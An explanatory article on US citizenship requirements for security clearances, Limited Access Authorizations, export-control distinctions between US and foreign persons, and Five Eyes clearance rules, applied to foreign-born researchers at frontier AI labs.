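# Security clearance and citizenship rules for foreign nationals in sensitive AI and national-security research

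## What a security clearance is and where citizenship enters

A security clearance is a government's decision that a named person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. Soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors need one to read classified files or join classified projects. In the United States, only citizens can hold a clearance. A foreign national, someone who is not a citizen of the country in question, can at most receive a Limited Access Authorization, which gives access to specified information for a single project.

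The citizenship rule long predates the AI industry, but it now affects frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. These labs employ many researchers from abroad, and some also work for military and intelligence agencies. In disputes about their employees, people often confuse largely unrelated rules. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that it needed a licence before it could release two of its models to any "foreign person". The department dropped the requirement on 30 June, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security. The department was using export law, which restricts a different group of people than the clearance rules do, and nobody's security clearance was at stake.

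### Classified information and its levels

Congress has passed some laws on official secrecy, but presidents have made most of the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. These orders set out who may classify information, what the classification levels are, who may see the information and when it is declassified. The U.S. Code section *§ 3161. Procedures* (2014) requires the President to set access procedures that bind every department and agency.

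The main order on classification, Executive Order 13526, dates from December 2009. Its text on govinfo, the government's document service, allows an official to classify information only when:

- the official has the authority to make original classification decisions;
- the US government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it;
- the information falls into a category on the order's list, such as military plans or intelligence methods;
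- the official can reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, officials must leave it unclassified.

A model that a private lab builds with its own money and staff does not normally meet the condition about government ownership or control, even if the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The lab's employees therefore need no clearance to work on it. They do need one when the lab takes on a classified contract, or when officials want to show them classified intelligence about a threat.

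The level of classification depends on how much damage disclosure could do. Under *EO 13526* (2010), Top Secret covers information whose release could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The standard is serious damage for Secret and simply damage for Confidential.

Many intelligence jobs also require access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence that agencies divide into compartments, often to protect a particular source or method of collection. SCI is an additional restriction, not a fourth level above Top Secret, and a person with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate approval for each compartment.

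A clearance at the right level does not by itself give a person access to classified information. Under the order, a person must have a favourable eligibility decision, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their official work requires the specific information. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance for a satellite project may not open a Secret file about submarines unless their work requires it.

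### Why a person needs a sponsor

A researcher cannot obtain a clearance before finding a job that requires it. For people in private industry, *§ 155.3 Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations limits applicants to those who need access to classified information in connection with their employment. The level of clearance they can receive depends on the documented need. In practice, an employer with classified work or a government agency identifies the post and sponsors the candidate. Government investigators then check the candidate's background, and adjudicators decide whether granting the clearance is "clearly consistent with the national interest".

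This arrangement limits the number of clearances, each of which requires a government investigation and adds another person who could leak classified information. An employer therefore decides whether to sponsor someone before the government judges that person's loyalty or reliability. If the judgement is unfavourable, the government denies the application and revokes any clearance the person already holds, at every level.

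Sponsorship does not exempt a foreign national from the citizenship rule. Under the same definition, a US citizen can apply for a security clearance, but an "immigrant alien" can apply only for a Limited Access Authorization.

### Five decisions about access

People often say someone has been "cleared" when they mean something other than a security clearance. At least five decisions can determine whether a person may take part in sensitive work in the United States. Different bodies make these decisions, and citizenship is not the test for all of them.

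| Decision | Who decides | Is citizenship or permanent residence the test? |
|---|---|---|
| A person's security clearance | A federal agency, after an employer or agency sponsors the person | Citizenship |
| A company's facility clearance, which allows the company to do classified work | The federal government; for most contractors, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Citizenship, for the directors and officers who must hold clearances themselves |
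| An export licence for technology that is unclassified but controlled | The Commerce Department or the State Department | Permanent residence is enough to make a licence unnecessary inside the United States |
| Eligibility for government employment | The hiring agency, under government-wide rules | Citizenship for most civil service posts, with exceptions |
| An employer's own vetting | The employer | Neither, although employment law limits what the employer may ask and do |

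A favourable result in one row does not guarantee one in the others. A citizen can work for the government for a whole career without a clearance, and a contractor's employee can hold a Top Secret clearance without being a government employee. A lab may be unable to show a researcher classified material even if it trusts the researcher after its own checks.

Employers have the most freedom over their own vetting. Just Security recommends risk-based vetting, in which labs match the checks to the harm a person's access could do. Most staff would face little more than an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. The few who could copy a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, would face much closer scrutiny.

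### US persons and foreign persons

Two sets of regulations control most American exports of sensitive technology. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, other defence articles and related technical data.

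Both regimes divide individuals into US persons and foreign persons. US persons are citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees, including people with asylum. Everyone else is a foreign person. The division matters even within the United States, because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's country.

A permanent resident, often called a green card holder, therefore passes the export test and fails the clearance test.

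**Example: one engineer, three legal positions**

*An engineer from India finishes a doctorate in California and joins a frontier lab on a temporary work visa. She is a foreign person. If her project involves technology that the United States controls for export to India, the lab needs a licence or an exception before it can show her that technology.*

*Some years later she becomes a permanent resident. She is now a US person, and the lab can give her the same technology without a licence. Her job, her colleagues and her family in India have not changed. The lab then wins a classified contract and wants her to lead it. It cannot sponsor her for a clearance, because she is not a citizen.*

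*After a further wait, normally five years from the grant of permanent residence, she can apply to become a citizen. Once she is one, the lab can sponsor her. Adjudicators may still weigh her ties abroad, but her citizenship no longer rules her out.*

Export law is meant to control where technology might go next, and it treats permanent residents as part of the domestic population. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore receive unclassified technical data about missiles without an export licence, while a British citizen on a work visa would ordinarily need one for the same data. Neither can hold an American clearance. Clearance rules place far more weight on allegiance, for which citizenship is a convenient but rough proxy.

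A foreign person's nationality affects whether they can receive controlled technology. Just Security points out that exceptions in the EAR let nationals of partner countries receive some of it without a licence. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for them under the ITAR. A lab may therefore be able to give a particular job to a Chinese researcher with a green card but not to one on a work visa.

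### How much of the AI workforce comes from abroad

These rules affect AI research because many of the leading researchers are not American by birth. Just Security reports that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also reports that 38 percent of researchers who published at the 2024 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and other leading conferences had taken their undergraduate degrees in China. The 70 percent figure is sound but older than it appears, and the 38 percent figure is not reliable as Just Security states it.

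The 70 percent figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Using papers from 2010 to 2021, CSET listed the 100 most-published US researchers, the 100 most-cited and the 100 ranked highest on the h-index, which combines output and citations. The merged lists contained 217 people, with affiliations current to September 2022. Fifty of them came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan.

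About 74 percent of this group had held university posts while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired. The figure is good evidence about who built the field in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about who trains models at a frontier lab today.

Just Security credits the 38 percent figure to MacroPolo, a former Paulson Institute think tank. The figure matches *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, version 3.0, a web page that carries MacroPolo's name but is very unlikely to be its work. MacroPolo closed in 2025 and, in its closing notice, ruled out any new publications on its site. The same web address carries *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, an article dated June 2020 that discusses conference data from 2024.

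The page's other numbers also conflict with the genuine record. It puts the share of China-educated researchers working in China at 11 percent, down from 16 percent in 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) puts the 2019 figure at 37 percent. Matt Sheehan helped create the original tracker. Just Security's further claim that 72 percent of China-educated researchers now work in the United States comes from the same page and is no more reliable.

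The genuine 38 percent figure measures where top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees. In 2022, 38 percent of those at American institutions had Chinese undergraduate degrees and 37 percent had American ones, as VnExpress reported in *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. The Chinese share had been 27 percent in 2019. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) put the Chinese share among top researchers worldwide at 47 percent in 2022, up from 29 percent in 2019.

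Two newer counts apply MacroPolo's method to NeurIPS 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, covers more than 10,000 authors. The Economist's, from March 2026, uses a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers.

| NeurIPS year | Source | Chinese first degree, all authors | Chinese first degree, authors at US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
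| 2019 | MacroPolo | 29% | 27% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 47% | 38% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 4 points higher than in 2022 |
| 2025 | The Economist | about 50% | about 35% |

The 2025 counts differ on whether American institutions have become more or less dependent on Chinese graduates since 2022, but all show that Chinese graduates make up a third or more of these authors. They also show more Chinese graduates staying in China. The Carnegie Endowment found that 69 percent of Chinese-origin researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2022, and suggested that China's booming AI industry and tighter American visa rules were the likely causes.

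These studies infer researchers' origins from where they took their first degrees, so none of them counts foreign nationals. A researcher with a first degree from Beijing may since have become an American citizen, fully eligible for a clearance. The method also misses people who arrived as foreign students at 18 and took an American first degree. The error is hard to judge but could be large. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) cites an estimate that half of the workers with advanced science and engineering degrees in the American defence industry were born abroad. Many of them must be naturalised citizens or work on unclassified projects, because the industry could not otherwise operate under its own rules.

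The distinction between permanent residents and citizens is especially important for researchers who stay a long time. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Many people can get a green card within six years, but most who started on a student visa would need longer to become citizens.

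Figures for the frontier labs are scarce because the companies do not publish them. The Economist examined 483 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list included marketing and design staff as well as researchers. When Meta set up its "superintelligence" lab in 2025, half of the lab's researchers were from China, according to a leaked staff list.

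## The American citizens-only rule and its narrow exception

The rule that only US citizens can hold an American security clearance comes from *Executive Order 12968*, signed by President Bill Clinton on 2 August 1995 and published in the Federal Register. The order covers civil servants, the armed forces, consultants and contractors' staff, so an AI lab with a classified contract must follow the same rule as the Pentagon.

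Section 3.1 of the order limits eligibility to citizens whose personal and professional history "affirmatively indicates loyalty to the United States", as well as honesty, discretion, sound judgement and freedom from conflicting allegiances. Non-citizens are ineligible regardless of their history. Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant.

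The same section forbids discrimination by national origin but not by citizenship. A naturalised citizen born in Tehran must meet the same written standard as a citizen born in Ohio, although adjudicators will usually worry more about relatives in Tehran than in Ohio.

Section 2.6 contains the exception. An agency may give a non-citizen limited access to classified information when:

- the agency has compelling reasons connected with its mission;
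- the person has special expertise;
- the access covers only a specific programme, project, contract, licence, certificate or grant;
- the United States could release information at that level to the country of which the person is currently a citizen;
- investigators can properly examine the last ten years of the person's life.

Because the information must be releasable to a person's home country, their access depends on what the United States shares with that country's government, even if they left decades ago. A Canadian can qualify for a good deal of information because the United States shares many secrets with Canada, but a Chinese citizen can qualify for almost none, however long they have lived in California.

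An agency head or a designated senior official can waive these conditions to further "substantial national security interests". The ceiling at Secret and the list of forbidden subjects come from the more detailed rules that agencies have written under the order, not from the order itself.

### How a Limited Access Authorization works

The main rule for contractors, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), is that they must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. The manual allows a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) in "rare circumstances", when a non-citizen has unique or unusual skills urgently needed for a specific government contract and no "cleared or clearable" US citizen is readily available.

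The word "clearable" makes the test much harder to pass, because an employer must consider citizens who could get a clearance as well as those who already have one. A contractor that wants a capable machine-learning engineer will struggle to show that no such citizen exists. It has a better case if it urgently needs one of the few people who understand a particular technique.

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles applications from its contractors. DCSA's *Limited Access Authorizations (LAA) for Non-U.S. Citizens* sets out the procedure:

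1. The contractor obtains either a written decision from a government disclosure official or an export licence from the State Department. An LAA does not itself authorise an export.
2. The contractor completes a form, DD Form 3134. The government's program executive officer, or an equivalent official responsible for the contract, must endorse it.
3. The contractor sends DCSA the form, proof of the person's foreign citizenship, the disclosure decision or licence, and any clearance certificate from the person's own government. It must also supply an approved technology control plan, which sets out which employees may reach controlled technology and under what conditions.
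4. If DCSA approves the application, the person fills in the standard security questionnaire. Investigators then carry out a Tier 5 investigation, the kind they use for Top Secret clearances, even though an LAA goes no higher than Secret.
5. If the result is favourable, DCSA grants access for the named programme or project, and cancels it when the work ends.

An older official guide, *Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) for Non-U.S. Citizens*, required a "Letter of Justification" from the contracting agency before an application could proceed. The current rule does not mention a letter but still requires approval by a senior official of the contracting agency, and the endorsed form now seems to serve the same purpose. In either case, a contractor needs the agency's support. *Procedural Points #5*, a guide from the law firm Tully Legal, reports that an agency official often proposes the LAA.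 It also describes interviews, separate counterintelligence assessments and a new justification at least once a year.

Even a successful applicant cannot use an LAA to see:

- Top Secret information;
- Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, two categories of nuclear information;
- communications security information, such as the details of encryption systems;
- intelligence information;
- information that the United States has not approved for release to the person's country, or has barred from foreign disclosure;
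- information that another government supplied;
- NATO information, unless the person is a citizen of a NATO country, that country certifies their clearance, and the access is for a specific NATO contract.

DCSA's procedure is slightly more flexible about material from other governments, and allows access if the government that supplied it consents in writing.

For AI work, the most restrictive limit on an LAA is probably the ban on intelligence information. A foreign national protecting a lab's model weights could not use an LAA to read a classified intelligence report about the hackers trying to steal them, and an evaluator could not use one to test a model on intercepted messages. An LAA suits a self-contained engineering problem, such as improving the software in a particular vehicle, much better than work that draws on many kinds of classified information.

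Even after approval, DCSA treats any access outside the approved scope as a compromise of classified information. It also prohibits contractors from sending a foreign national abroad on work that involves classified access. Non-citizens must wait for the final decision, whereas citizens can often start early because the Code of Federal Regulations lets agencies grant them temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, while an investigation continues.

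### How often the exception is used

The government does not appear to publish a current total of LAAs. The most useful figure is old and covers only one employer. *Guidance for Employing Foreign Citizen Scientists and Engineers* (Balakrishnan, Howieson and Lee, 2013) reported that the Naval Research Laboratory had hired 17 non-citizens in ten years and that none had received an LAA. They could do only unclassified work until they became citizens.

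The report does not state how many of the 17 applied, so the figure is not a refusal rate. The figure still matters because the laboratory could hire a foreign citizen only after normal recruitment and extensive paid advertising had failed to find a qualified American. These scientists had already met something close to the hardest part of the LAA test, yet the exception played no part in their work.

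Officials at the time were more interested in making scientists citizens sooner than in widening the exception. White House and military staff had spent three years discussing a pilot scheme of "expedited citizenship for service". At a workshop in June 2012, they considered expanding an existing programme that offered quick naturalisation to military recruits with scarce skills. Most participants decided that it suited scientists badly because scientists would not effectively support current operations and would have no clear career path in the Reserves. The workshop instead set up a group to explain the existing routes to citizenship. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimated that those routes could take from five to more than twelve years.

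### How adjudicators judge naturalised and dual citizens

A naturalised citizen can show a naturalisation certificate or a US passport to the employer's security officer and apply like any other citizen. Adjudicators decide the case under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect across the executive branch in June 2017. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) contains the full directive.

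SEAD 4 contains 13 guidelines, on subjects including debt, drugs and criminal conduct. Adjudicators weigh them together under what the directive calls the "whole-person concept", considering both favourable and unfavourable information. Guideline A, on allegiance to the United States, states that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators can look only for signs of its absence, such as support for sabotage or espionage.

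Most naturalised citizens with ties abroad have more reason to think about Guidelines B and C.

| | Guideline B: foreign influence | Guideline C: foreign preference |
|---|---|---|
| The concern | Someone abroad could pressure or persuade the person, or the person has divided loyalties | The person has acted as though they prefer another country to the United States |
| What can raise it | Close relatives or friends abroad, if the contact creates a heightened risk; large foreign investments; failure to report foreign ties | Acquiring another citizenship; hiding a foreign passport; entering or leaving the United States without a US passport; taking a post in a foreign government or army |
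| What can mitigate it | Low-risk country or relationship; deep and longstanding ties to the United States; rare and casual contact; prompt reporting | Dual citizenship from birth or parents, with no sign of preference; conduct before becoming a US citizen; low-risk country; willingness to renounce a citizenship that conflicts with US security |

People have some control over the conduct that Guideline C covers but much less over the circumstances that Guideline B covers, because they cannot choose where their parents live or how the government there behaves. Adjudicators must consider, among other things, whether the country is known to target Americans to obtain secrets.

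Neither holding dual citizenship nor using the rights of a foreign citizenship is disqualifying unless there is an objective sign of a conflict with American interests or an attempt to hide something. This is a change from 2013, when Balakrishnan and colleagues told defence laboratories that naturalised citizens could apply for clearances only if they were willing to renounce every other citizenship. Under SEAD 4, that willingness is only one of several factors that can help an applicant.

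The Department of Energy did not expect the new directive to change the outcome of its cases. ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) called it a major shift, because clearance holders across the government could now keep foreign passports and, within limits, use them. Previously, this policy had applied only to access to sensitive compartmented information. ClearanceJobs' description is more accurate for a naturalised engineer with a second passport.

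In ClearanceJobs' *Guideline C and Security Clearances* (2026), a clearance lawyer warns applicants that voting in a foreign election or receiving foreign health insurance may trigger a review. SEAD 4 lists neither as a potentially disqualifying condition, so the warning is best read as a guide to what an investigator might ask about, not as a list of prohibitions.

**Example: a refusal without a finding of disloyalty**

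In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, Pentagon administrative judge LeRoy Foreman (2026) considered the case of a 35-year-old dual citizen of Iraq and the United States who wanted to work near Baghdad as a linguist for a US defence contractor. The man had fled Iraq in 2013 after a militia threatened him, come to the United States as a refugee, and become a citizen in 2019. In 2023 he sold his American home and moved back to Iraq with his wife and children.

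The government alleged foreign preference because the man lived in Iraq. The judge rejected the allegation because living abroad is not among the conditions in Guideline C. The man had also let his Iraqi passport expire and offered to give up his Iraqi citizenship.

The judge ruled against him on foreign influence. He spoke to his parents and siblings in Iraq every week, did most of his banking there and had taken money from relatives. He feared for his family's safety and told his children not to reveal that they were American. Applicants with family in a hostile country face a "very heavy burden of persuasion". The judge applied that standard to Iraq because powerful groups there target Americans, and concluded that threats to the man's family could put too much pressure on him.

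This case was unusually difficult because the job would have kept the whole family in Iraq, and the man had no lawyer, witnesses or supporting documents. Other applicants with parents in Baghdad will not necessarily fail. But the decision shows that a citizen can behave properly and still lose because of what others might do to the people they love. The process can also be slow. The man applied in September 2023 and received his answer in February 2026.

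### Nuclear information

The Department of Energy runs its own system for nuclear secrets. Restricted Data, a category that Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act, covers subjects such as nuclear weapons design. The department grants "access authorizations" for this information and for special nuclear material, such as plutonium. These are the department's equivalent of a security clearance and, despite the similar name, are unrelated to an LAA.

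The two levels are L and Q. For background investigations, the Code of Federal Regulations groups L with Secret and Confidential, and Q with Top Secret. The department has its own procedures for disputed cases, but it has to apply the same SEAD 4 guidelines as other agencies.

The citizenship rule also covers nuclear secrets, even though they fall under a separate system, because Executive Order 12968 includes them in its definition of classified information. Contractors cannot use an LAA to give foreign nationals access to them. Even a lab with excellent foreign evaluators therefore needs a citizen with the right access authorization to check a model's answers about bomb design against the real designs.

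### Why a refusal is hard to challenge

Executive Order 12968 requires an agency that refuses an applicant to explain its reasons in as much detail as national security permits. The applicant can ask for the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing and appear in person. They can also appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of whom must come from outside the security field.

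An agency head can withhold any of these protections by certifying that providing it would reveal classified information and damage national security, and nobody can contest the certification. The order also states that its review section "creates no procedural or substantive rights".

Foreign nationals are in an even weaker position. The review section covers people who fail the standards in section 3.1, the first of which is citizenship. Tully Legal advises that a person who loses a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) has no appeal. This may not hold for contractors' staff, because under the Pentagon's personnel security manual, unfavourable decisions about them go through its review programme for industry.

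Courts offer little further help. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state after the Navy refused him a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissal. The Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Harry Blackmun, that the Board could not examine the reasons for the refusal.

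Courts usually presume that people can appeal against official decisions. The Court held that this presumption "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security" (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*). Adjudicators still rely on the opinion. In the Iraqi linguist's case, Foreman cited it for the principles that nobody has a right to a clearance and that decisions should err, if they must, "on the side of denials".

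The reach of *Egan* is less certain. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Louis Fisher (2009) argued that officials and scholars had read too much into the case. The Court was originally asked what Congress had intended the Board to do. Its broader remarks about presidential power went beyond that question, yet people often cite them as if they gave the President unchecked control over secrets.

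The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes a lawsuit against the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. In 2013, the petitioner asked the Supreme Court to clarify whether judges can review a refusal of clearance that involves unconstitutional discrimination. *Egan* does not clearly answer this, because it concerned an administrative board's powers under a statute.

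A ruling in favour of applicants on that point would mainly help citizens, such as a naturalised engineer who believes an agency refused her because of her religion. A foreign national would have to challenge the citizenship rule itself, because the agency has made no judgement about their character that a court could correct.

### One evaluator under three sets of rules

A Canadian AI evaluator, for example, might work in Virginia for a contractor that must test a military planning model on Secret data. Her job is to test models for errors and dangerous behaviour.

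A Canadian on a work visa needs a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) to see the classified data. Her employer must show that she has an unusual skill, that the contract urgently needs it and that no suitable citizen is readily available. The employer might succeed if she invented the test method. A disclosure official must also agree that the data can go to a Canadian, and investigators must look into the last ten years of her life, many of which she spent in Canada. A clearance from her own government could support the application, and agreements between allies may offer other routes.

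Even with an LAA, she cannot see any intelligence reports in the test data. The contractor has to separate them from the rest or give that part of the job to a colleague. Her access ends when the project does, and a follow-on project needs a new application.

Once she becomes a permanent resident, export law treats her as a US person, but she still needs an LAA for the Secret data, and her access still depends on what the United States would release to Canada.

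Once she is a naturalised citizen, her employer can sponsor her for a clearance without having to prove that her skills are rare. If the early checks are clean, she may get temporary eligibility while the investigation continues. She can access Top Secret and intelligence information if her work requires it and the agencies concerned approve.

Her parents live in Ontario and her brother works for the Canadian government. She must report these ties, and adjudicators will consider them under Guideline B. Canada is a close ally, so she is unlikely to have to choose between her family and the United States. She can remain a Canadian citizen, and having acquired that citizenship at birth counts in her favour under Guideline C. She should disclose her Canadian passport and use her American one to enter and leave the United States.

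If a colleague with the same career but parents in Beijing applied, he would probably face the heavy burden that the Iraqi linguist failed to meet, although his settled life in Virginia would give him a stronger case than the linguist had.

### The case for a line at citizenship

The best argument for the rule is that citizenship is easier to verify than loyalty. An employer can check a passport or naturalisation certificate in minutes, and any other employer would get the same answer. Testing an individual's loyalty would be slow and uncertain, particularly if their records and former neighbours are in a country that will not cooperate with American investigators.

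The wait for naturalisation also gives investigators a record of the applicant's life in the United States to examine. Applicants then swear allegiance to the country. For most people the oath reflects a decision about where their future lies, though it proves little about someone who intends to deceive.

A third reason for the rule is that some secrets came from other governments, which may have shared them on the understanding that only certain people would see them. A simple citizenship rule makes that promise easier to keep.

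The main objection to the rule is that citizenship is a poor proxy for loyalty. SEAD 4 states that no positive test for allegiance exists. Some convicted spies have been American citizens from birth, while the rule excludes foreign nationals who have spent their adult lives in the United States and have no wish to help another country. Naturalisation also does not remove the pressures that worry adjudicators, since a new citizen's parents may still live abroad.

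Dual citizens can hold clearances, even though many of them owe legal duties to another state. This weakens another common defence of the rule, that foreign nationals owe such duties. The government assesses dual citizens by examining the particular country, their ties to it and their conduct. It could assess permanent residents in the same way, and already does so for LAA applicants, who undergo a more thorough investigation than citizens seeking the same level of access.

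The citizenship requirement is therefore easier to defend as a way to save work than as a judgement about who can be trusted. It is most useful where investigators cannot check a person's past or where a hostile government could threaten their relatives. It adds much less when applied to a Canadian or British researcher who has lived in the United States for ten years.

The objection applies most strongly to the narrowness of the exception. Agencies could keep the general rule but make LAAs easier to obtain for long-term residents from close allies, for instance by requiring proof of a special skill but not proof that no citizen could do the job. They would still have to decide what information each person's country may see. The current arrangement hurts agencies as well as researchers. The Naval Research Laboratory hired 17 foreign scientists, then had to keep them away from its classified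 research until they became citizens.

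## What Five Eyes membership gives a foreign national

The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence unusually closely. A British or Canadian researcher's clearance from home does not count as a clearance in the United States, because the alliance is an arrangement between governments and gives individuals no right to see classified information.

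Citizens of Five Eyes countries still have an advantage over other foreign nationals. Their governments can send them to posts that give them access to classified American information, but only while they hold the post. American officials also release far more information to these countries than to most others, which makes it easier for their citizens to get a Limited Access Authorization (LAA).

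### What the governments share

Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy each built their own signals intelligence relationships with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the *UKUSA Agreement Release* from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency.

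On 5 March 1946, Britain and the United States signed a peacetime agreement, now called UKUSA. Over the next ten years they wrote and revised its appendices, some of which deal with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agreement was still the foundation of signals intelligence cooperation in 2010, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

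In the 1946 text, the two sides agreed to exchange intercepted messages, foreign documents and equipment, studies of communication patterns, code-breaking results and translations. The five countries now exchange all their signals intelligence by default, along with their methods and techniques, according to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). By contrast, an agency needs a reason to share most other secrets with its partners.

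The public knows little about the current exceptions. In 2017, Privacy International, a campaign group, sued four American agencies for the records. It obtained appendices from as late as 1961 but not the agreement now in force.

Other agreements cover other kinds of secrets. The 1961 General Security Agreement between Britain and the United States, which the lawsuit revealed, requires each government to protect the other's classified information at least as well as the sender does, and to use it only for the purpose for which the sender supplied it. Neither may pass it to a third government without the sender's consent, a restriction known as the third party rule.

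Privacy International objects that governments have applied the third party rule to their own oversight bodies, so those bodies cannot examine what the intelligence agencies receive. It accepts that the sender's control can also protect people. Canada gave the United States inaccurate intelligence about Maher Arar. American officials held him for 12 days and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured.

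Under the 1961 agreement, classified information normally travels through "government-to-government channels". As an exception, an annex allows the United States to send material directly to a British-owned firm in America if the firm has a reciprocal clearance and the information is releasable to Britain. The annex has no similar exception for a British citizen who takes a job at an American company.

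### Five different clearance rules

Each country decides for itself whom to clear. The table below draws mainly on official guidance:

- for the United States, DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*;
- for the United Kingdom, the UK government's *National security vetting*;
- for Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Security Screening* (2025);
- for Australia, AGSVA's *Sponsoring a Non-Australian Citizen's Security Clearance* (2025), from the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency;
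- for New Zealand, GCSB's *Authorisations, Security Clearances And Briefings* (2025), from the Government Communications Security Bureau, the country's signals intelligence agency.

| Country | Is citizenship required? | Can permanent residents qualify? | Residence or background | Who can make an exception? | What does an allied clearance do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, at every level | Only for an LAA | Ten checkable years for an LAA | Nobody, for a clearance; an agency head can waive the LAA conditions | Supports an LAA application |
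| United Kingdom | Depends on the post | For some posts | Job advertisements often ask for about 5 years in the UK for Secret work and 10 for Top Secret | The department responsible for the post | Supports official visits and joint work |
| Canada | Only for Top Secret and above | Yes, up to Secret | Ten years of background for Secret and above | The President of the Treasury Board, temporarily | The ally's vetting agency can help confirm the person's background |
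| Australia | Yes, without a waiver | Only with a waiver | A checkable background, longer for higher levels | The head of the sponsoring body, or its chief security officer | AGSVA can recognise and transfer it, after a waiver |
| New Zealand | No, but agencies prefer citizens | Yes | Usually 5 or 10 years, often in any Five Eyes country | The agency that grants the clearance | No general right of transfer, but time in an allied country counts |

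The United States has the strictest rules of the five, and Canada has recently moved closer to them. Since 6 January 2025, only Canadian citizens have been able to obtain a new Top Secret clearance. The Department of National Defence's *Is your security clearance up to date?* (2026) says non-citizens who already hold one can keep it until it expires but must become citizens. The directive limits this grace period to five years.

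The Canadian directive does not require citizenship for a Secret clearance. The checks cover identity, credit history, criminal record and ten years of background, and include an assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. A British citizen with permanent residence in Canada can therefore hold a Secret clearance, while in the United States she could get only a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which is not a clearance.

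Australia normally limits clearances to citizens but makes exceptions more easily. A government body that wants to employ a foreign national submits a waiver with a risk assessment, an "exceptional business case" and its reasons for preferring that applicant. The waiver covers one job for a limited time, and the sponsor must review it every year. AGSVA must still find the person suitable for a clearance.

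If the person holds a current clearance from another Five Eyes country, the sponsor can ask AGSVA to recognise or transfer it. AGSVA then confirms the clearance with the agency that issued it. This is the closest any of the five countries comes to a portable allied clearance, but the person still needs a job in Australia, a sponsor and a waiver first.

New Zealand is the most open. GCSB states that foreign nationals may receive a clearance if agencies can mitigate the risks. One ordinary department that applies this is the Ministry for Primary Industries (MPI), which is responsible for farming, food and biosecurity. Its *What is a national security clearance?* states that MPI prefers New Zealand citizens but also considers people who have been citizens or residents of Five Eyes countries for five years for a Confidential clearance, or ten years for Secret and Top Secret.

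Under that wording, an Indian citizen who had lived in Canada for ten years could meet the minimum requirement for Top Secret clearance in New Zealand. She might still fail the vetting by the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS). The NZSIS sometimes gives a "qualified" assessment, most often to people with strong ties to another country, and this can keep them out of some jobs.

The intelligence agencies ask for more. According to the New Zealand Intelligence Community's *How to apply*, the ideal applicant has been a New Zealand citizen for at least ten years. The main alternative is to be a New Zealand resident who has been a citizen of another Five Eyes country for ten years. Applicants also usually need a background that investigators can check for the past 15 years, or back to the age of 18. The New Zealand Defence Force accepts permanent residents for some military trades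 if they have spent the last five years in any of the five countries, according to its *Citizenship and security*.

Much of the preference for Five Eyes residents comes from the difficulty of checking a person's past elsewhere. MPI lists time spent outside the five countries among the most common reasons vetting cannot be completed. Canadian officials can use information from allied vetting agencies for people who have lived abroad. This sharing can help anyone who has lived in an allied country, including non-citizens.

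In the United Kingdom, the department responsible for a post sets its clearance requirement. Security Check (SC) allows regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) allows regular access to Top Secret material. United Kingdom Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, does the vetting, according to its *Vetting explained*. Departments also apply separate nationality rules to civil service jobs, so a person could be suitable for a clearance but ineligible for the post.

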